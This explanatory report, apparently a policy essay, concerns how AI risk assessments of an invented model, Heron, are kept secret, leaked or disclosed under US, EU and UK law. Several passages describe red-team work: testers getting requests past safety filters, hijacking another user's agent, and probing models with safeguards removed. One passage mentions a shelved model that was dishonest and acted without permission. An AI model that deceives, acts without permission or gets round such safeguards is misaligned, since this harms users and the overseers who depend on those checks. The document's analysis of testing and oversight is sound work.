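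AI companies normally want to sell a model as soon as it is ready, so a delay makes people wonder why. Outsiders can infer more from a delay if companies rarely delay models for other reasons. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that a company would delay a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the company also delays 20% of harmless models, because of bugs or a shortage of computers, a delay raises the outsiders' estimate from 10% to 31%. If it delays only 2% of harmless models, the estimate rises to 82%.

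Outsiders can be badly wrong when they guess why a company held back a model. OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's honesty and its habit of acting without permission, but an outsider who knew only that it had been shelved might have assumed it was too good at hacking.

Some official actions reveal a finding more clearly. Anyone who learns that the NSA's director has designated Heron a covered frontier model can roughly infer the headline finding, even though the threshold and the scores remain secret. Allowing only security firms and software makers to use the model reveals almost as much.

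The main finding is only useful to a hospital or a bank if somebody there acts on it, and other people may notice when they do. The problem is worse with software repairs. If Heron finds a flaw in widely used software, the maker has to send the repair to millions of customers, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. They can then attack anyone who has not installed the repair. The maker usually has to accept this risk, because keeping quiet would leave everybody exposed to the next person who finds the flaw.

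### When others find the same thing

Heron's main finding can become known without a leak, once outsiders test the model or a competitor builds something similar. Anthropic expected other models to catch up with Mythos, and the security experts who wrote to the administration did not think it was unique even then.

This limits how long secrecy is worth having. If a rival model will match Heron in six months, only the chance of a leak before then matters. With p at 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 2.5% for 50 people and 63% for 2,000. A small group could probably keep the headline finding secret for as long as it mattered. A leak in year five would be irrelevant, except perhaps to officials who worry about how their decision will look.

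Testing a released model does not always reveal what its developer knows. Customers get Heron with its safeguards on, so they may see only refusals where Alder's testers saw successful attacks. Outsiders may also elicit less capability from Heron because they lack Alder's methods. They can rediscover findings more easily when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because they can then remove the safeguards and try their own tools for as long as they like.

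Individual software flaws are also hard to keep secret. Heron's nine flaws were all in the software before Heron looked, so another model or a patient human can find them too. Secrecy allows time for repairs, but that time gets shorter as more people use capable models to search. Other confidential information is much less likely to be rediscovered. Nobody outside Alder is likely to write the same 30 private test items, and an agency's embarrassing decision not to act on the findings can stay hidden indefinitely.

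### Collections and thieves

A government that receives assessments from several companies will probably keep them together, so a thief who gets in could learn about every model at once. For sixteen years, American companies that held dangerous chemicals used a similar collection, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, to file lists of their chemicals, assessments of where their security was weak, and plans for protecting each site.

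CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* notes that the law behind the program expired in July 2023, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was still running the program's chemical database six months later. On 19 January 2024 CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti, and its own database sat behind the same kind of equipment. Within a week an intruder had broken into the Ivanti device and installed hidden software for sending it commands, which the intruder used several times over two days. CISA found out when an outside researcher and one of its suppliers passed on warnings, and it took the system offline.

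In June, CISA (2024) told the companies that it had found no evidence that the intruder had stolen data or got beyond the Ivanti device. It added that the files were encrypted and the keys hidden from the intruder. The Department of Homeland Security had been less reassuring in an April notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025), a Republican senator, later made public. The department wrote that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the old system recorded too little of what happened inside it. It also disclosed that copies of the encryption keys were stored in the same environment, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them.

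Both statements can be true, because finding no evidence of theft means little when a system keeps poor records. The department also told Congress that much of the information might be available from public sources, except the personal details of 506,191 people it had checked for terrorist links. This claim is more plausible for a list of chemicals than for a company's own account of its weak points.

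The incident is stronger evidence that secrets can be exposed through ordinary equipment than that collections of them attract thieves. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, who may have been looking for chemical secrets or simply trying every vulnerable Ivanti device on the internet. The agency that was breached had itself warned the rest of the government about the equipment, and it could not establish afterwards what the intruder had read.

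Splitting a collection of assessments across several stores does not always make it safer. Suppose each store has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. If five assessments are in one store, there is a 2% chance that all five are stolen. If they are in five separate stores, there is almost a 10% chance of losing at least one, and the average number lost is the same. A single store may also be better guarded, because an agency can put its best security staff in one place. Separation helps when the pieces are more dangerous together than apart, as the layers of the Heron assessment are, or when a large collection attracts thieves who would not bother with a small one.

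### Does too much secrecy cause leaks?

Critics of official secrecy often argue that governments cause leaks themselves by classifying too much information. Justice Potter Stewart made the best-known version of this argument in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote that when everything is classified, nothing is, because careless and cynical people begin to disregard the system. An official who has seen "secret" stamped on a newspaper clipping may not take the stamp seriously when it appears on Heron's attack code.

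There is some evidence that people close to the system treat classification markings lightly. In the same case, Max Frankel, a New York Times journalist, swore that high-level leaks of classified information were routine between reporters and officials in Washington. Twenty years earlier, President Truman had cited a CIA-commissioned Yale study as finding that newspapers and magazines had already revealed 95% of the country's secret information. If the figure was roughly right, either officials were classifying far too much or the press was publishing far too much, but the figure alone does not show which.

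Pozen accepts that overclassification is a real problem and considers leaks partly a response to it. But he argues that leaks also help sustain overclassification, because they let some useful information reach the public and other parts of the government despite being classified. A government that stopped every leak would face more political pressure to classify less.

Some of the evidence he collects also counts against Stewart's argument. Career staff handle secret papers every day and would see the most needless classification markings, yet they usually regard leaking as disloyal and leak less than their political superiors. The officials in the Harvard survey mostly explained their leaks by what they wanted to achieve, such as correcting a false story or drawing attention to a policy, and those motives would remain even if every marking were justified. A convincing test would compare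 how often an agency's real secrets leaked before and after it cut back what it classified. No published study seems to have done this.

Overclassification may do more harm by increasing the number of people who need access. When routine work involves secret documents, an agency has to clear more staff, so N rises even if respect for secrecy doesn't change. Overclassification can also push conscientious people into breaking the rules. If officials classified the whole Heron assessment as highly as its attack code warrants, someone who wanted to warn a hospital about the main finding would have to get it declassified, keep quiet, or share it without permission.

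## What does the law protect, and what must be disclosed?

American officials cannot classify the Heron assessment just because it is dangerous. Alder, a private company, wrote it, and the government can classify only information it has some claim to. The confidentiality of an unclassified assessment depends on separate laws about commercial secrets, infrastructure and AI, many of which carry light penalties for leaks or none. Some other laws require companies to publish some findings, and others protect people who reveal them.

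### Classifying a company's assessment

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information, and FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* lists it as the order in force. Information must meet four conditions to be classified. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include technology related to national security, weak points in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from disclosure. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it.

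Very few people can classify something new. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials who have received the authority in writing.

Whether the government can classify a result also depends on who ran the test and why. If the NSA tests Heron, it can classify the results because it produced them. If it pays Alder to run the tests, it can classify those results too, because Alder is producing them for the government. But if Alder tests Heron for its own purposes and keeps the report to itself, no agency can classify it.

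The law is less clear when Alder voluntarily gives CAISI a copy. The White House left "control" undefined. The government could probably classify the copy it holds, and could certainly classify its own analysis, but that would give it little power over Alder's original. The order's sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. If Alder were none of these, it could apparently publish its own findings even after an agency classified the government's copy.

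Alder would have much less freedom with a score on the NSA's classified benchmark. The score would come from the government, and at Alder, only cleared staff could see it. If one of them copied it into Alder's report, that passage would be classified too, because anyone who restates classified information has to carry over its markings. The government can also impose secrecy on a private invention under a 1951 law, but only if someone applies for a patent on it.

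The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they significantly doubt that something needs classification, they must leave it unclassified. They must also mark which passages are classified and, where practicable, put them in a separate annex or write an unclassified version. An agency could therefore classify Heron's attack code and still send hospitals the main finding.

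Officials must also choose a date or an event that will end the secrecy. If they cannot settle on an earlier one, the secrecy lasts ten years by default, and they can extend it to 25. For Heron's nine software flaws, an event such as installing the patches would work better than a date.

Classified information stays classified after a leak. An official who reads Heron's classified headline in a newspaper still cannot confirm it or correct it in detail. The White House press secretary faced this problem with the Gaither Report in 1957.

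The order creates no crimes, so prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act is older than the modern classification system and protects information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. A person who passes such information to someone not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. When the information is spoken, prosecutors must also show that the speaker had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

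### Nuclear weapons data

Nuclear weapons data is secret from the start, as the Nth Country bomb design was, even if the government neither owns nor controls it. Executive Order 13526 leaves this "Restricted Data" to the Atomic Energy Act, which covers information about designing, making and using the weapons. If Heron wrote a workable bomb design during a test, the output on Alder's computers would apparently be Restricted Data before any official saw it. No court seems to have ruled on a design written by an AI model.

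No similar rule covers germ weapons or cyberattacks. If Heron described how to make a pathogen more lethal, the description would be Alder's unclassified property unless the government had some claim to it.

Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person intends that result. Courts have never fully tested whether the Constitution allows these penalties against a publisher who worked the information out himself. In 1979 a judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make privately produced knowledge secret.

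### Unclassified information in federal files

Anyone can use FOIA to request CAISI's copy of the Heron assessment, but not the copy on Alder's servers. CAISI could consider withholding its copy under several exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, and Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside sources.

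Until 2019, companies claiming Exemption 4 usually had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. That year, in a case about grocery stores' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court decided that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Alder's assessment would probably qualify if CAISI had made that promise.

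CAISI's own test results are harder to withhold, because CAISI did not obtain them from anyone. If Alder and CAISI gave Heron the same 50 tasks, Alder's score could have stronger protection than CAISI's. CAISI could still withhold passages that reveal what Alder told it, and Exemption 5 covers drafts and internal advice. An agency can also classify unclassified results after someone requests them, but its head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part and consider each document separately. There is already a FOIA lawsuit over the American framework for testing models.

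FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, whereas the Trade Secrets Act does restrict disclosure. Under the Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's confidential information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must be fired. Prosecutors have seldom used the law. It is also aimed at serving officials, which leaves a gap for former officials much like the one FERC found when a former chairman talked. Companies get more practical help from a 1987 executive order that generally requires agencies to warn them before releasing their confidential information, which gives them time to sue.

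#### The infrastructure law of 2002

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to persuade companies to tell the government about their weak points. The Act protects information that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection. This information is exempt from FOIA and state openness laws, and opponents in a civil lawsuit cannot use it directly without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authorization faces up to a year in prison and dismissal.

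To get this protection, Alder would have to send the assessment to the Department of Homeland Security. Giving a copy to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, or to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, would not by itself be enough. The information must also concern critical infrastructure. A flaw in a water utility's control system clearly does, but the finding that Heron can break into a typical mid-sized company may be too general. If Congress required Alder to give the assessment to Homeland Security, it would lose this protection because the submission would no longer be voluntary.

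#### The cyber threat-sharing law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fits Heron's raw outputs better because it covers "cyber threat indicators", which include software flaws and methods of exploiting them. A company that shares these in the prescribed way gets protection from lawsuits, keeps its trade secret rights and can expect the government to withhold the information from FOIA requesters. But the Act would give little protection to Heron's main finding, its scores or Alder's elicitation methods.

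On 5 December 2026 the Act was still in force, but its latest extension was due to expire on 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Congress had let the Act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it for short periods. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law*, 2026). Long-term renewal stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, insisted that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

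If the Act expires, information that companies shared under it stays protected. But if Heron found a tenth flaw on 12 December, Alder's lawyers might want to assess the risk of a lawsuit before the engineers told anyone.

### State laws on AI risk

The federal laws above mostly protect information that a company chooses to hand over. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to report on catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters (2025), its duties began on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

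These companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. They can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A reader of Alder's published summary would therefore at least know that something was missing, which readers of the newspaper accounts of secret assessments did not always know.

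Other reports go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It also has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives access to a secure portal for both kinds of report. The office must restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and both kinds are exempt from the state's public records law.

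Even so, California may never see most of the Heron assessment. The law requires summaries, so Alder would not have to send the state its test items, elicitation methods or raw outputs. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly for hacking. There must be a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If Heron's main danger is that it helps a criminal who directs it closely, Alder could argue that this part of the law does not apply.

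Under California's SB 53, a developer that fails to report or makes a materially false statement can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no penalty for an official who leaks a report. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a contract with the NSA could override a duty to report to the state.

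In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed strengthening California's AI rules with mandatory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut models down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If outside assessors had to examine models, more people would probably have access to sensitive findings.

#### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Developers can redact their published documents on the same grounds as in California, and they send the same kind of internal-use summaries.

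New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation. New York's office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, while SB 53's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. Copies that New York's office passes on are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's confidentiality clause appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421 from public records requests, but the requirement to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably follow the obvious intent, and a company could also rely on the state's general exemption for trade secrets. Still, a requester could use the error to argue for disclosure.

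Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer may therefore have to send overlapping reports about the same model to several state offices.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them with fines on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

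Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the law to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion is a useful safeguard against theft, and the American state laws do not require it.

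The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. An official who leaks can be disciplined under EU staff rules, but the Act sets no criminal penalty, so prosecution depends on national law.

The Act gives little detail on what an assessment should contain. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a company gives the AI Office a "Model Report" on its risk assessment and safeguards, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. The company also publishes a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it can leave out commercially sensitive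 details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The AI Office is supposed to receive the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. If the NSA had classified part of what Alder knew about Heron, Alder could lawfully leave that part out. European officials might then assess the model without the finding that most worried American officials.

Journalists and others can ask for the AI Office's documents under the EU's 2001 law on public access. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. If disclosure would only harm a company's commercial interests, the Commission must also consider whether an overriding public interest justifies releasing the document. Alder's elicitation methods may therefore be better protected as a security risk than as a trade secret.

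### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers its records. Officials can withhold information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the electronic-intelligence agency, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. They must weigh that interest before withholding other information to protect national security or commercial interests. Information that a company supplied in confidence is separately exempt if the company could successfully sue over its release.

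The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Members of the intelligence services commit an offense if they disclose, without permission, anything they learned through their work. For other officials and government contractors, the disclosure normally has to be damaging and concern defense, intelligence, foreign relations or crime. Classification markings alone do not determine whether a disclosure is an offense.

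The part on crime applies to information whose disclosure is likely to result in an offense, so it could cover the most dangerous layers of the Heron assessment, such as working attack code or a way around Heron's safeguards. Prosecutors would have a harder case with the headline finding, because learning that Heron is good at hacking does not show anyone how to hack. A leaker could not use the public interest as a defense.

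The National Security Act 2023 replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939, and is aimed at people who work for foreign powers. Someone who obtains protected information for a foreign power, intending to harm the country's safety or interests, can get a life sentence. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison, so a spy who copied Alder's elicitation methods could face prosecution even if no government had classified them.

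### Employees who report a danger

An Alder employee may think the company is hiding how dangerous Heron is. SB 53 bars companies from silencing or punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

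The California law does not protect people who go to a newspaper. It covers employees, so it probably does not protect an outside evaluator working inside Alder. It also cannot authorize anyone to give the state classified information. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labor law protects workers who report some dangers to public safety. A 2016 federal law gives people in every state immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

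Federal employees can sometimes go to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to cut marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. His agency fired him for disclosing unclassified "sensitive security information". In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that disclosing it did not remove his whistleblower protection, because a statute would have had to bar the disclosure, and only a regulation clearly did.

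A CAISI employee who revealed an unclassified finding about Heron might therefore keep his job if he reasonably believed it showed a substantial and specific danger to the public. He would have to be careful with Alder's commercial details, which the Trade Secrets Act may cover. If the finding were classified, he could safely take it only to people entitled to receive it, such as an inspector general. NSA employees fall outside this law and have to use separate channels for intelligence staff, so one of them could be fired for a disclosure that would be protected if a CAISI employee made it.

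The EU's whistleblower directive goes further than SB 53 because it can protect someone who goes public. The person must usually have reported the problem to the authorities first and received no adequate response, or reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. National rules on classified information still apply. In Britain, a worker whose disclosure is an offense, for example under the Official Secrets Act, loses whistleblower protection for it.

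### What investors must learn

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks, and investors can sue if its registration statement is misleading on a point that matters to them. Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 disclosed that the company had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. The company said it based this judgment more on the overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models than on what current models had done.

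This was a headline finding stated with its main qualification. Newspaper accounts of leaked assessments often left out the qualification. A company's securities lawyers have good reason to include it, since omitting it could lead to a lawsuit.

Investors do not get a full assessment this way. Companies have no general duty to reveal everything that might interest a shareholder, and they can describe a risk without disclosing test items or attack code. American securities rules also forbid companies to include classified information in a registration statement. If the NSA had classified the headline finding about Heron, Alder would have to warn investors without revealing it.

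Listed companies must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. If someone stole the Heron assessment from Alder, Alder's investors might learn of the breach before all the agencies that held a copy had checked their own systems.

### What the press can publish

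American law gives much less protection to an official who leaks an assessment than to a newspaper that prints it. The Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers decision of 1971 made it very difficult for the government to block publication in advance. In 2001 the court also protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he played no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern. A reporter who receives Heron's headline finding without helping anyone steal it would have a strong argument for the same protection.

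That protection has limits. The Espionage Act has no exception for journalists, and a companion law specifically covers publishing secrets about codes and communications intelligence. The government has never convicted a reporter at a conventional news organization for publishing classified information. But in 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. Prosecutors can also pressure reporters to identify their sources. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak cases.

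Britain gives publishers less protection than the United States does. A journalist who knowingly publishes damaging information that an official leaked can commit an offense under the Official Secrets Act. A British newspaper could therefore face a much greater legal risk than an American one for printing the same page about Heron.

The table compares the main protections. Its last column gives the penalty for disclosing the information, not for failing to report it.

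| Law | What it protects | From whom | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 and the Espionage Act (US) | Classified information that the government owns, controls, or had a part in producing | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Discipline or dismissal; up to 10 years in prison if the information concerns national defense |
| Atomic Energy Act (US) | Nuclear weapons data, whoever produces it | Anyone without authorization | Up to 10 years in prison, or life with intent to harm the US or help a foreign country |
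| FOIA Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act (US) | Companies' confidential information in federal files | The public and competitors | Up to 1 year in prison and dismissal, for federal employees |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (US) | Infrastructure information given voluntarily to Homeland Security | The public and opponents in civil lawsuits | Up to 1 year in prison and dismissal, for federal employees |
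| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (US, due to expire 11 December 2026) | Software flaws and other threat information | FOIA requesters | Discipline under agency rules |
| SB 53 (California) | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports and employee reports | Public records requesters; for internal-use reports, also staff without a need to know | None specified |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Public records requesters; for internal-use reports, also unauthorized staff | None specified |
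| AI Act, Article 78 (EU) | Trade secrets, investigations and security information | Anyone not involved in applying the Act | None in the article; EU staff rules and national law apply |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 (UK) | Intelligence information, and damaging information on defense, foreign relations or crime | Anyone without authorization | Up to 2 years in prison, including for some publishers |
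| National Security Act 2023 (UK) | Protected information and trade secrets | Foreign powers and people working for them | Up to life in prison, or 14 years for trade secrets |

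## How do AI companies give assessments to governments?

California and the European Union require the largest AI companies to send officials some of their findings. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power and depend on voluntary agreements. Under these agreements, a company usually gives the institute access to the model before release, so government testers do not have to rely on the company's own report. The company also shares confidential information about how its safeguards work, and the testers tell the company what they found.

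### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two American agreements in August 2024, both with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) both describe the arrangement as voluntary.

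Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under updated memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

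Neither of NIST's announcements explains who may see a company's material, how long the government may keep it or what happens if an official leaks it. It is also unclear what the tests cover. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI should publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### From handover to feedback

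Suppose that Alder, the developer of the invented model Heron, has a similar agreement with CAISI. If Alder offered only the version it plans to sell, the testers might mostly learn how often Heron refuses, so they also need a version without safeguards. NIST reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic gave both institutes a range of versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to get past progressively stronger defenses. They could also measure the model's capabilities without refusals lowering its score.

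Besides models, Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of its filters and access to the scores that the filters produced. It also shared a description of how its safeguards fit together, weaknesses it already knew about, internal reports and detailed rules on which requests to block. Anthropic found that all this helped the testers concentrate on promising targets.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025. For these tests, OpenAI similarly gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models with the protections removed, according to CyberScoop. AISI confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

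A package like this would be more dangerous if it leaked than most of the Heron assessment, because it would show how Alder's defenses work and where they are weak. Alder would have to trust the testers with it before they had written any of their findings.

#### Who runs the tests

In an early published example, engineers and scientists from the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. NIST reports that experts from the NSA and CISA helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and that the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped it with the biology tests.

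CAISI now brings together specialists from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Members regularly give CAISI feedback, and evaluators from across the government can join in the tests. CAISI needs this help because it could hardly hire its own specialists in every kind of weapon. But each agency that takes part adds people who know the findings, and some of them will tell their superiors.

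#### Where the results are kept

NIST does not state in its announcements where CAISI stores its results, but this probably depends largely on where CAISI runs the tests. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. If CAISI tested Heron on an ordinary government network, the results would normally be unclassified and subject to FOIA requests. If CAISI used a classified network, only people with security clearances could read the results, so Alder's own engineers might be unable to see the details of what their model had done.

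#### What the company gets back

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its public release on 5 December 2024, and NIST published its summary 13 days later. The summary covered hacking, biology, and whether o1 could help develop AI. On an American test of improving other AI models, o1 achieved on average 48% of the best improvement humans had made, compared with 49% for the best older model. The testers had limited time and resources and called all their findings preliminary.

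Companies can do more with a detailed finding than with a score. In work that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, government testers found a method that got a wide range of harmful requests past Anthropic's filters. Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because similar methods would still have worked if it had blocked only that one.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought that certain flaws in one of its agents were useless to an attacker because of other defenses. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. If OpenAI had received only a list of the flaws, it might have continued to dismiss them.

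During critical periods, Anthropic talked to the government testers every day. Daily talks speed up repairs, but they also mean the two sides share much of the most sensitive information in conversation, which is harder to trace than a document.

#### Who else hears

Assessment findings also reach recipients other than the company. The UK government says that UK AISI's findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. In the United States, members of TRAINS may learn of a result through their work on the tests. Neither arrangement regularly includes hospitals or software makers, so an official who wants to warn one has to find another way to do so.

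### Nuclear testing in a classified setting

The strictest published arrangement concerns nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it is created, so a company that tests its own model could produce secrets it is not allowed to hold. Its staff might also fail to recognize a dangerous answer, because the facts needed to check it are classified.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

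The company still needed something it could use outside that environment. After a year of tests, NNSA listed signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explains that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company's staff. NNSA could therefore pass on what it had learned without revealing the secrets behind it. The staff used the list to build a filter for conversations with Claude.

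The two sides also had to check the filter without NNSA sharing classified information or Anthropic sharing its users' private conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. The two sides repeated this process to make the filter more precise.

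In the test, the filter caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. Real users mostly ask harmless questions, so the test gave only weak evidence about how often the filter would raise false alarms in practice. In practice, it did raise false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and users discussed them. A second check, which looked at several flagged conversations together, recognized these as harmless.

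Anthropic's account of this work gives the filter's scores but not what NNSA concluded about Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, so readers can't tell from it how much danger the filter guards against.

### The British terms

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) set out its terms in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. It aims to publish a selection of its findings, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It could not test every model, so it chose models by how risky they seemed, based partly on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

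UK AISI also limits its own responsibility. It does not declare any model safe or guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and it leaves release decisions to the company. If UK AISI warned Alder that Heron could break into company networks, Alder could still release Heron.

In December 2025, DSIT, the British science department that UK AISI belongs to, signed an agreement for the government on closer cooperation with Google DeepMind. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. The two sides will also exchange information on new security risks and on signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It has rules for personal data but none on keeping test results secret. The two sides may have covered this in a separate agreement.

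In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organizations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this was reportedly the first time a company had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. UK AISI had tested an earlier version in April and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

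British officials reportedly feared that American companies were turning protectionist. In public, the government was milder and noted that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. One withheld model does not establish a policy, but it shows how weak the British position is, because UK AISI could not require access. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

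### Executive Order 14409

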